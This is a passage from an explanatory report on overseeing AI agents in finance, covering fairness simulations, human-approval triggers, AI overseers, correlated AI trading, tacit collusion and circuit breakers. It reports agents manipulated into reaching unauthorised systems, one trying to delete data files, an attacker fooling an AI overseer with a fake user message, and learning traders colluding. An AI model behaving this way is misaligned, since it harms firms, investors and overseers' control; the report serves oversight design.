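The uncertainty is 0.30 for ordinary files and 0.65 for thin ones. If *λ*, the agent's caution, is 0.3, the penalties are 0.09 and 0.195. The local check tests only whether applicants with the same score receive the same decision. Every agent passes, but the thin-file group has lower scores and therefore fewer approvals.

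The researchers simulated 200 such agents for 400 steps. The agents became more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses, and the gap in approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, even though no local check failed. In another version, a monitor tracked the overall gap. When the gap passed 5 points, the monitor reduced the authority of some agents and corrected their caution. The gap then stayed at 5.2 points.

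The simulation proves that passing a local check doesn't guarantee a fair overall result. It is much weaker evidence that agents create discrimination by working together. Each simulated agent on its own approves fewer thin-file applicants, so monitoring a single agent's approval rates by group would reveal the gap. The local check missed the gap because it compared the wrong thing. The rise in caution was also an input to the simulation, and the simulated monitor could read the true gap without delay or error. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say that the size of the effect won't carry over to real lending.

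A chain of agents shows a collective effect more clearly. Suppose one agent screens applications and a second decides those that remain, and a rule allows each agent a gap of up to 5 percentage points between two groups' pass rates. If each agent passes 90% of the applicants it sees from group A and 86% from group B, both comply, with gaps of 4 points. But the lender approves 81% of all applicants from group A and 74% from group B, a gap of 7 points.

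Experiments with language models suggest that discussion between agents can also increase or reduce bias. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) built 20 groups of three models to predict credit risk or income. Most measures of the gap between men and women were typically a little smaller for the group than for its members. In rare cases a gap was up to ten times as large for the group, although a ratio can exaggerate the change when the original gap is small. The models are also more than a year old.

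In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to favour a group. When all the agents had the same bias, the system's bias exceeded the sum of their individual biases. This is stronger evidence of interaction than the Santander simulation, but the researchers introduced the bias themselves.

The rest of the Santander paper proposes ARIA, a set of controls for whole populations of agents. It includes a register of agents and what each may do, monitoring of overall results, and a series of responses ranging from closer monitoring to shutdown. Staff would regularly practise on realistic cases to maintain their judgement. The paper doesn't claim that Santander uses ARIA.

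ARIA's main new indicator compares the mix of decisions that agents make with the mix the lender expects:

> *M*₂ = 1 − *D*/ln 2

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. *M*₂ is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. In a second simulation, *M*₂ gave a median of 65 steps' warning before forbidden actions became too common, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only those actions. But the researchers had designed the agents' harmless decisions to change for 70 steps before forbidden ones increased, so most of the extra warning came from the simulation's design. Unless the lender counted the groups separately, *M*₂ would also miss a rise in refusals for group B that was offset by a fall for group A.

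De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose five stages of field tests, including a comparison of *M*₂ with simpler methods such as CUSUM. They note that a bank has an incentive to find that its own design works. A lender can measure approval rates at the end of the whole process before those tests are finished. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* already treats assessing models together as sound practice, because models can share data and assumptions.

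## When should a person have to approve a decision?

In the lender example, reviewing every refusal took two full-time employees, even though the lender decided only 100 applications a day. An AI agent can take thousands of actions a day, so a firm has to choose which actions need human involvement and what form it should take. A person can approve each action before it takes effect, supervise the system and intervene when something looks wrong, or set the boundaries within which the system acts alone.

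The Financial Stability Board listed six forms of human oversight in the draft guidance it published in June 2026:

| Form | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | Health insurance claims, where accuracy matters more than speed |
| Human on the loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | A chatbot alerts an employee when a customer seems frustrated |
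| Human in command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its guardrails | Highly autonomous agents |
| AI in the loop | Respond to alerts from an AI that helps with monitoring | Staff follow up automated alerts |
| Kill switch | Halt the system or reduce its authority in steps | Disabling algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against the AI's decisions | A customer challenges a loan refusal |

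The top three rows are approval, supervision and boundary-setting. The other rows can be combined with any of these. For example, a customer can appeal against a refusal whether or not an employee approved the refusal.

### The case for each

Requiring approval gives a person the chance to stop every harmful action before it does harm. This matters most when nobody can undo the action, as with an instant payment. The approver can also use information the system lacks. If an invoice arrives with new bank details, she can phone the supplier on a number she already has and discover a forgery that fooled the agent.

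Supervision makes better use of people's time than approving each decision when most actions are harmless and mistakes are easy to reverse. A supervisor also sees many decisions together, so she may notice that refusals have doubled in one district, which someone approving loans one at a time could miss. But she needs enough time to step in before an action causes harm. Citigroup's monitoring teams failed to stop its mistaken sale in nearly 14 minutes. According to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), the Board's draft warned that agents might stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to intervene quickly.

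For very fast decisions, boundaries are the only realistic option, because nobody can approve an order that matches in a fraction of a millisecond. People can also set boundaries more carefully than they can approve individual actions. They can take a week over a payment limit, test it on old cases and ask colleagues, and software then applies it equally strictly to every payment that day. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an older OpenAI paper, describes agents as reliable enough for a reasonable user to let them act alone in certain defined circumstances. Defining those circumstances is the hard part, because an agent can still do harm in a way the person who set the boundaries never considered.

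### What the Financial Stability Board recommends

The Board published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. It contains 12 voluntary practices, four on governing AI across the organisation and eight on managing each use, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the practice on human oversight bases the level of oversight on how important and risky the use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the AI is.

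For agents that move money, the June draft already suggested approval by one or two people for transactions above a certain value, which the Board did not specify. It also suggested limiting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment. Agents would also need approval for high-risk actions or steps outside their original task.

The Board strengthened its recommendations on agents in the final version because of feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks that agents pose, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. It now considers more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses, and it wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. DIGIT reports that in one of the Board's case studies, people could manipulate agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems during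 tests at a large life insurer, and one agent tried to delete data files.

The Board also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their human-resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It replaced this with a warning that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret the goals they receive in unexpected ways.

Like an employee, an agent needs an identity, limited access and a manager who answers for it. But managers usually give an employee more authority after a year of good work, because a careful person tends to stay careful. A year of good work is weaker evidence of how an agent will behave. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the Financial Stability Board as noting that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. It therefore seems sensible for an agent's extra authority to lapse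 whenever the firm changes the agent's model, tools or instructions.

The financial industry had replied to the draft in July. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), a trade body, broadly agreed with the Board's account of the benefits and risks. It wanted the practices to remain principles-based and proportionate, and objected to turning them or the case studies into prescriptive requirements. The Institute of International Finance, another trade body, called the account of benefits and risks fair and balanced in its *Response to Consultation*. Both welcomed the point that firms also take a risk by not adopting AI.

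GFMA's position makes sense for the approval triggers. A $10,000 payment is routine for a large company's treasurer but could be a retired customer's savings, so a single threshold for all firms would work poorly. The final guidance lets each firm choose its own triggers, which is compatible with GFMA's position. But a firm could set a trigger so high that its agents almost never reach it, and still have a clear rule to show its supervisor. The guidance may also become less voluntary in practice. The law firm Skadden, in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expected even the draft to influence how supervisors work.

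### How much can people review?

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the firm sends 2% of them to a person for approval. If each of these 200 cases takes six minutes, review takes 20 hours a day. Three employees working eight-hour days can manage this, but they will spend 83% of their time on it.

Cases arrive at uneven intervals, so a queue forms. If arrivals are random and review times vary widely, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about eight minutes before one of the three employees opens a case. A fourth employee would cut the wait to just over a minute. An eight-minute wait hardly matters for a supplier's invoice, but a share's price may change in that time. An approval for a share order therefore needs an expiry time and a fresh price check, like a SAGE-Fin receipt.

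If volume grows tenfold, the same 2% becomes 2,000 cases and 200 hours a day. The firm would need about 30 reviewers. If it keeps three, it can review 240 cases properly and leave 1,760 waiting, or it can give each case 43 seconds, which is enough time to read the amount and the payee's name but not to phone the supplier.

To keep the review work at 20 hours, the firm could escalate only 0.2% of actions. That is safe only if the trigger reliably picks out harmful actions, which is difficult when they are rare, as the earlier calculation of false alarms showed.

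### How well do people catch automated errors?

Even an unhurried reviewer may miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by having students watch gauges during a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

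People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewers who approve an agent's decisions may therefore miss a larger share of its errors as the agent improves.

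In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online participants to predict outcomes such as whether borrowers would repay, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score improved their predictions, but they could not judge how accurate the score or their own predictions were, and they did not adjust their reliance on the score to its actual performance. This matters for approval because a reviewer adds safety only if she can tell when the system is wrong.

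None of these participants was a bank employee reviewing an agent's payments. A trained reviewer with time, access to other records and a job at stake might well do better. But professionals have made similar mistakes. Citigroup's trader and one of its monitoring teams both failed to act on hundreds of warnings.

Human approval protects a firm only from the harmful actions that the trigger escalates and the reviewers catch. Suppose an AI system takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them are harmful, and the trigger escalates 8 of those 10. If reviewers catch 60% of the harmful actions they see, they stop an average of 4.8 a day, which is less than half of the total. If they catch 90%, they stop 7.2. Better reviewing can't stop the other two, because reviewers never see them.

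The Financial Stability Board's draft recommended that firms reward the quality of reviewers' decisions, track how often reviewers overrule the AI, and investigate those who always approve. But the approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully someone reviews. If 8 of 200 cases were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 96% of the cases, and a reviewer who never looked would approve 100%.

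A better test of reviewers is to plant errors among the decisions they check, as airports do when software adds images of fake weapons to baggage scans. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 46% and 74%. Planting also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers more alert. The software has to cancel any planted payment that a reviewer approves.

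*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board think retaining overall accountability is more important than having a person approve decisions. Accountability gives managers a reason to build good controls, but to stop a particular payment, the firm still needs a block, a limit or a reviewer.

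### Choosing what to escalate

A trigger based only on value wastes reviewers' time on large, routine payments and misses small payments to fraudsters. Adding novelty and reversibility helps, because a payment to an unfamiliar account is more likely to be wrong and a payment the firm can recall does less damage. A simple rule combines all three. Escalate a payment if:

> *p* × *s* × *V* × *c* > *r*

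Here *p* is the probability that the payment is wrong, *s* is the share of the money the firm would lose if it were wrong, *V* is the value of the payment, *c* is the reviewer's catch rate, and *r* is the cost of a review. The left side is the loss a review prevents on average.

Suppose a six-minute review costs $6 and reviewers catch 60% of wrong payments. Payments to familiar accounts are wrong once in 1,000 cases, and payments to new accounts once in 100. The firm loses all the money from a wrong payment if it can't recall it, and 10% if it can. The rule then gives these thresholds:

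| Account | Firm can't recall the payment | Firm can usually recall the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| New | $1,000 | $10,000 |

With a single threshold of $5,000, a person would have to approve a routine $50,000 payment that the firm could recall, but not an instant $3,000 payment to an account the firm had never paid before. Under the thresholds in the table, a person would have to approve only the second payment.

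The thresholds also depend on how many wrong payments reviewers catch. If reviewers catch only 20%, because they are tired or lack the right information, all four thresholds triple. The rule leaves out the cost of delay and of good payments blocked by mistake, and including either would raise the thresholds further. The probabilities are also hard to measure. A fraudster who learns the thresholds will stay below them, so the value should include other recent payments to the same account, and "familiar" has to refer to the bank account, not the supplier's name.

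Suppose the new trigger escalates 110 of the 10,000 daily payments instead of 200. Review then takes 11 hours a day, or 110 hours if payment volume grows tenfold. According to the rule, each review is still worth its cost, so the firm should hire more reviewers. If it can't, it should raise all four thresholds by the same factor until reviewers have time for every escalated case.

The firm can also ask people to approve accounts and spending limits instead of individual payments. If an employee checks a supplier's bank account once and sets a monthly limit for it, the agent can make later payments without further approval, while software enforces the limit on each one. The number of approvals then grows with the number of new accounts, which may rise much more slowly than the number of payments. If the firm also holds payments to new accounts for a day, a reviewer can check them in the morning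 instead of interrupting other work.

### Should other AI systems watch the agents?

In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board accepted that monitoring may in some cases need to be continuous or performed by AI, although firms and individuals would remain accountable. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI as human oversight* links this to the limits of human review at scale. Capacity is a strong argument for AI monitoring, because an AI overseer can read every one of 100,000 daily actions with the same care at any hour.

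Suppose the firm goes back to escalating 2% of 100,000 actions, and 80 of the 2,000 escalated cases are harmful. Thirty reviewers who catch 60% of the harmful cases stop 48. If an AI overseer screens the 2,000 cases first and forwards 200, including 90% of the harmful ones, three reviewers can check them and stop about 43 at the same catch rate. The firm stops about five fewer harmful actions but needs 27 fewer reviewers. The reviewers may also catch more than 60%, because more than a third of the cases they see are now harmful, up from one in 25.

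The result depends heavily on whether the agent and the overseer make different mistakes. If both use the same model or read the same false document, the overseer will miss some of the agent's errors. Suppose it misses 30% of the harmful cases for this reason and catches 90% of the rest. It then forwards about 50 harmful cases to the reviewers, who stop about 30. An attacker can also target the overseer directly, as testers did with a fake user message in the system Zabolotnii described.

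A firm can reduce these risks by using an overseer model from a different developer and giving it the bank's own records instead of the agent's explanation. The firm should also let the overseer block or escalate actions but never lift a fixed limit, so that those limits still apply if the overseer is fooled.

People should still review a random sample of the cases that the overseer dismisses. Reviewing 50 cases a day for 20 working days would turn up about 3 harmful ones if the overseer's mistakes were independent of the agent's, and about 10 if the two shared 30% of their errors. That difference would show up within a month or two, unless the documents that fool the agent and the overseer also fool the reviewers.

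## What happens when many firms' AI systems react at once?

An AI overseer can miss an agent's errors if both rely on the same model, and separate firms that rely on the same model can make the same errors. If many firms' AI systems misread the same news, or their monitors reach similar limits on the same day, prices can fall much further than any firm planned for, even if each runtime layer works as designed.

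Small investors use such systems too. Robinhood, an American retail broker, reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026).

### How safe firms can add up to an unsafe market

Suppose ten firms hold the same share. Each has a fallback that sells its whole position once the share has fallen a set amount from the morning's price. One firm's limit is a 3% fall, the next is 3.5%, and so on up to 7.5%. Each sale lowers the price by a further 0.8 percentage points. Then bad news causes a 3% fall.

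| Step | Limits that trigger a sale | Total fall in the price |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | | 3.0% |
| 1 | 3% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 4% and 4.5% | 6.2% |
| 4 | 5%, 5.5% and 6% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 6.5%, 7% and 7.5% | 11.0% |

The news alone lowered the price by 3%, and the fallbacks increased the fall to 11%. Every firm followed its own rules, and a test of any single fallback would have shown a fall of only 0.8 percentage points.

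A cascade continues as long as each sale pushes the price past the next limit. If the limits were a full point apart (3%, 4%, 5% and so on), the first sale would take the fall to 3.8%, short of the 4% limit, and the selling would stop. So ten limits that are each sensible alone can be dangerous together if they are similar, which is likely when firms set them with the same models and recent price data.

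The example assumes that every sale has the same effect on the price. Under the square-root law, ten equal sales together move the price only about three times as much as one, and the cascade would stop after three firms, at a fall of 4.4%. But the law describes normal markets, where lower prices attract buyers. In a crash many buyers withdraw, so the result could be closer to the one in the table.

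Xia and colleagues call this risk "correlated exits" and describe it as plausible but not observed among AI traders. The same mechanism operated without AI in October 1987, when many American funds followed a strategy called portfolio insurance and sold more index futures as prices fell. Their sales added to a one-day fall in stock prices of more than 20%. AI would make such cascades more likely if it made traders more alike, and several experiments have tested whether it does.

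### Do AI traders copy one another?

Herding, in the strict sense, means ignoring your own information and following the crowd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) found that language models herded less than people did. They used language models to rerun a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and then chooses to buy, sell or do nothing.

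Four models replaced the professionals in the experiment. Depending on the version of the experiment, the models followed their own signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They disregarded their signals in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models disregarded a signal and traded, they traded against the crowd.

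This independence was partly a mistake. In one session, the price had fallen to 15.52 after a series of sales, and two agents bought despite receiving bad signals. One reasoned that a bad signal still left a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100, so it valued the asset at 30. It ignored the earlier sales, which suggested that other traders had received bad signals too.

Hansen and Lee then told the models when following the crowd would be profitable. In one version of the experiment, following the crowd was the best choice in 82% of decisions. The models did so in 47% of decisions with this guidance and never without it. A firm that tunes its model for profit may therefore bring herding back.

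In another variation, the researchers used red for good news and green for bad news, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong. If all firms had used that model, they would all have bought and sold the wrong way at once, even without copying each other. The more advanced Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected, and all four models are now old.

### When the best choice depends on what others do

In a run on an investment fund, an investor may want to leave only because others are leaving. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, simulated a fund with 50 investors, of whom 30 could withdraw early. Withdrawing pays 1. Early withdrawals force the fund to sell assets at a loss, so the payoff from staying depends on *W*, the number of others who withdraw:

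> payoff from staying = 2*θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*)/(50 − *W*)

*θ* measures the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1. At *θ* = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody withdraws but only 0.79 if all 29 other investors do. An investor should stay if she expects fewer than 20 withdrawals and leave if she expects more. Between *θ* = 0.5 and *θ* = 0.77, a calm outcome and a full run are therefore both possible.

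The researchers compared two kinds of AI investor. One used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff. The other was DeepSeek R1, a language model that reasons in text. The Q-learners all withdrew when *θ* was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. The copies of DeepSeek R1 all had the same prompt, but they made different choices within the uncertain range because some predicted that the others would stay and some didn't.

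In another version, the fund either paid 2 or defaulted and paid nothing, with the same average as before. DeepSeek R1 compared the averages and behaved much as it had. The Q-learners withdrew almost regardless of how strong the fund was. For example, if the fund pays out nine times in ten, staying is worth 1.18 on average even if all 29 others leave. But each default cuts a Q-learner's estimate by a tenth, so two in a row would take it from 1.18 to 0.95, below the guaranteed 1 from withdrawing. A learner that then withdraws rarely gets a chance to correct its estimate.

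Giving each investor a slightly different estimate of *θ* made the language model more predictable. Every copy now predicted that the others would withdraw if their estimates were below some threshold, and total withdrawals closely matched the predictions of economic theory. The Q-learners still withdrew too often when the estimates were noisy, but their disagreement kept them from all withdrawing at once.

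Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied price bubbles instead of runs. In their market, six AI agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods, and the forecasts determine the price:

> price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05

The asset pays a dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, so its true value is 60. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. But if everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98, so an inflated forecast nearly comes true. Agents earn more when their forecasts are closer to the price, regardless of the asset's true value.

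The researchers tested 15 models in markets made up of copies of a single model. Three models, GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Gemini Flash, kept the price at or near the asset's true value of 60. Five formed bubbles, and four of those did so in every run, with average peaks at least 13 times the true value. The other seven formed no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased. In the original experiment, people formed bubbles in five of six markets. Among the models, bubbles came mostly from those of mid-level ability, which could extrapolate a trend but did not settle on the true value.

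Mixing the models made the outcome much harder to predict. When each of the six models traded only with copies of itself, just two formed bubbles, so someone who tested each model separately would have judged the other four safe. When the researchers put all six in one market, a bubble appeared in about half of 50 runs with the same setup.

Bubbles could form because the more advanced models changed their behaviour. One market combined Gemini-3-Flash with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that forms bubbles. Gemini-3-Flash first forecast a price of 60, then began to predict what the others would forecast and joined the trend. It earned more than they did, and the bubbles formed and burst faster. GPT-5 Mini also joined the trend but made the swings slower. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to the price formula, which nobody had given it, so it may have recognised the published experiment from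 its training data.

### More capable models, more similar errors

Using a mix of models reduces risk only if the models make different mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do by giving seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the price, its recent trend, its volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, the study removed the part of its trades explained by the gap between price and true value, then checked whether the remaining parts were correlated across models.

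Pairs of models traded more similarly when they scored higher on general ability tests. A pair's average score explained about half of the variation in how similarly the two models traded. Whether the same company had built both models made no significant difference, so buying models from several developers may not protect a market much.

The arithmetic is the same as for monitors that share a data source. In the experiment, the variance of a single model's unexplained trading was 0.021. Averaging seven independent models would have reduced it to 0.003, but because the models were correlated, averaging any number of them could not reduce it below 0.010.

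The evidence for the link with ability is weak. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent. The method also treats every trade that the price gap doesn't explain as potentially harmful, but capable models may agree because they all respond sensibly to the same trend or analyst report.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which AI traders gradually replaced traders who acted at random. With neutral commentary, prices stayed closer to the true value than in a market of random traders. In other runs, every trader received eight comments per round claiming the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. The average pricing error in an all-AI market reached five to seven times its level with random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, down from 100%.

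The comments also told the traders to use the lower value, so the models were partly following instructions. A firm could reduce this risk by separating commentary from trusted price data. Still, the experiment shows that a shared false source can harm a market even if no trader copies another. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues more generally that a market able to absorb random errors may not withstand correlated ones.

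### Why the experiments disagree

The Federal Reserve experiment suggests that AI could calm markets, while the other three show how it could unsettle them. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers rewarded the agents and what information they gave them. Hansen and Lee's traders received separate signals and earned money according to the asset's true value, so independent judgement was usually rewarded. In Saxena and colleagues' market, an agent that kept forecasting the true value would earn nothing once the others' forecasts had pushed the price far from it. Ross and colleagues gave every trader the same commentary, so all of them were exposed to the same errors.

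The type of AI also matters. In the fund simulation, Q-learners and a language model behaved differently under identical rules, as did two language models in the bubble experiment. General claims about "AI investors" are therefore hard to defend.

Real markets combine these conditions. Firms hold different positions and have some private information, but they read much of the same news, and a fund manager who is right too early can lose clients before prices recover. The calming result seems least likely to hold in a crisis, when everyone is reacting to the same few headlines.

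None of the four experiments gave agents the kind of automatic fallback that caused the ten-firm cascade. Wang and Saxena came closer to testing this. They measured how three language models traded, then put hundreds of agents that made the same decisions into a simulated market. When 400 agents sold as prices fell, they deepened a crash the size of the one in May 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic halts and hard loss limits that operated outside the model removed the effect.

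Loss limits helped in this simulation but caused the damage in the ten-firm example. The effect of a limit probably depends on what it triggers and on whether many firms reach it together. Freezing a system's orders reduces selling in the market, whereas a fallback that sells everything adds to it.

### Can trading systems learn to collude?

Traders who act alike can also make a market worse in calm times. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $50 is worth $52, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by one cent. If they compete, each buys about 67,000 shares, the price rises to $51.33, and each earns about $44,000. If each buys only 50,000, the price stops at $51 and each earns $50,000. Both earn more by trading less, but other investors see a less accurate price.

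Either trader could earn about $56,000 by buying 75,000 shares while the other holds back, a one-time gain of $6,000 over cooperating. If the other trader responds by competing from then on, the first trader loses almost $6,000 in each later round, so cooperation can last without any agreement.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that trading systems could learn such restraint. They simulated well-informed traders that used reinforcement learning in a repeated trading game. The traders earned more than they would have under competition, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

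The restraint arose in two ways. The first was the threat just described, in which a trader that saw an unexpected price move started trading aggressively, which punished whoever had caused it. This worked only when random trading was low enough for a trader to notice cheating, and when many other investors paid little attention to information. Under other conditions, the systems held back without any threat because they gave up on aggressive strategies after a few unlucky losses and never tried them again, much as the Q-learners gave up on staying in the fund. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning.

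In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion", arguing that collusion requires an agreement and wrongdoing requires intent. His point matters for deciding whether anyone has broken the law, but it matters less for other investors, who get worse prices either way.

Runtime limits would not catch this behaviour, because a system that trades too cautiously stays well within them. Only someone who could compare several firms' trading with the information those firms had would have much chance of detecting it. The evidence so far comes from simulations with simple learning systems and doesn't show that real trading firms' systems behave this way.

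### How do circuit breakers work?

Since no firm can see a cascade across the whole market, exchanges use circuit breakers, which give people time to check the news, arrange money and decide whether to buy. The main American one measures how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. NYSE's *MWCB FAQ*, from the New York Stock Exchange, gives these thresholds:

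| Level | Fall in the index | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| 2 | 13% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| 3 | 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The first two levels of the market-wide circuit breaker apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m., and according to an SEC notice, each can halt trading only once a day. After a halt at 7%, the breaker therefore doesn't halt trading again until the fall reaches 13%. NYSE's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) reminds certain member firms that they must join an industry-wide test of the mechanism every year.

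A separate rule called Limit Up-Limit Down covers individual stocks. It blocks trades outside a band around the average price of the last five minutes, which is usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

Wang and Saxena included this rule in their simulation. In 300 runs in which false news set off the selling, the five-minute pause never started, perhaps partly because a fall that ends within 15 seconds can't trigger it.

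### May 2010, August 2015 and January 2016

On 6 May 2010, a large American fund began selling about $4.1 billion of S&P 500 futures. Its program sold at a rate of 9% of recent trading volume and ignored the price. According to American regulators' joint report on that day's crash, fast traders then passed the contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

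At 2:45 p.m., the Chicago exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Its software had detected that the next trades could set off a chain of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price reaches a set level. Like the monitor in a Simplex system, the software acted on a prediction instead of waiting for the damage. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the futures price recovered.

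The five-second pause was enough to stop the fall in futures prices because the main problem was a brief shortage of buyers. It might not have been enough if the news had justified a lower price. The pause covered only the futures. Many shares kept falling for several more minutes, and some traded for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The market-wide breaker did not stop trading that day because the Dow Jones index fell by about 9%, and the breaker's lowest threshold was then a 10% fall. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of its listed shares, and its operators afterwards suggested that market-wide breakers could prevent a repeat, according to WatersTechnology's *Industry Seeks Market-Wide Circuit Breakers*. A halt on one exchange has a limited effect if sellers can send their orders to another.

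The single-share pauses introduced after 2010 were tested most severely on 24 August 2015. Shares opened sharply lower, and the pauses stopped trading nearly 1,300 times in about 470 shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares). The S&P 500 fell only about 5% at the open, so the market-wide breaker was not triggered.

Each pause worked as designed for the security it halted but made other securities harder to price. Dealers value an exchange-traded fund using the prices of the shares it holds. Many of those shares were paused or had not yet opened for trading, so dealers couldn't tell what the funds were worth and offered very low prices. One fund that held the companies in the S&P 500 in equal amounts briefly fell more than 40%, though its holdings had fallen far less.

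China's stock market circuit breaker failed within a week of its introduction in January 2016. A 5% fall in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January. It reached both again on 7 January, after only about 15 minutes of trading in total, and the regulator suspended the breaker that night.

China's thresholds were so close together that an investor still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell before the second. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the price tends to move toward a nearby threshold. Investors were also worried about China's currency and economy that week, so nobody can say how much of the fall the breaker caused. The American thresholds are farther apart, at 7% and 13%. The 7% breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and the fall did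 not reach 13% on any of them.

AI traders could strengthen the magnet effect. A system that learns from past crashes may find that selling at a 6% fall is better than waiting for the halt at 7%, and if many systems learn this, they will sell together.

### Should there be a market-wide switch for faulty AI?

A price-based circuit breaker affects every trader, whatever caused the fall. In her speech *Agents of change* on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised the idea of a control aimed at AI (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that if agents respond in similar ways to the same triggers, they could make markets more volatile under stress.

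In a speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading market-wide "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She raised this as a question for research, along with whether firms could build public policy aims into their agents' goals. She did not say who would operate such guardrails or what would trigger them.

*Project Logos* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. BIS, which serves central banks, runs the project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to find out which conditions make the models' decisions more or less alike. In June 2026 the project was still under way and BIS had not reported any results.

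No possible operator of the switch would have everything it needs. An exchange can stop trading at once, but it sees only the orders sent to it. A regulator can order every exchange to stop, but it receives much of its data too late. The developer of a popular model could cut off all its customers within minutes, but it doesn't know their positions, and it would have to decide whether to halt its own business. An exchange acting on rules agreed with regulators in advance seems the most practical choice, but it would also need to know which orders come from AI. European exchanges already record which algorithm made a decision, but these records don't show whether the algorithm is a language model or a few lines of ordinary code.

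Choosing the signal that triggers the switch is harder. Suppose an exchange tracks 200 AI traders that normally buy or sell independently with equal probability. By chance, 65% or more would be selling in fewer than one in 10,000 readings, so a reading that high is strong evidence that they are reacting to something in common. But after bad news, 90% might sell for good reasons. In Ross and colleagues' simulation, agreement among AI traders improved prices when their information was right, so a switch that acted on agreement alone would often stop trades that were correcting the price.

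To tell the two apart, the operator would need evidence of a fault, such as proof that a widely used news item was false or a warning from a model's developer. Such evidence may arrive too late. The worst of the 2010 crash lasted minutes, while regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation.

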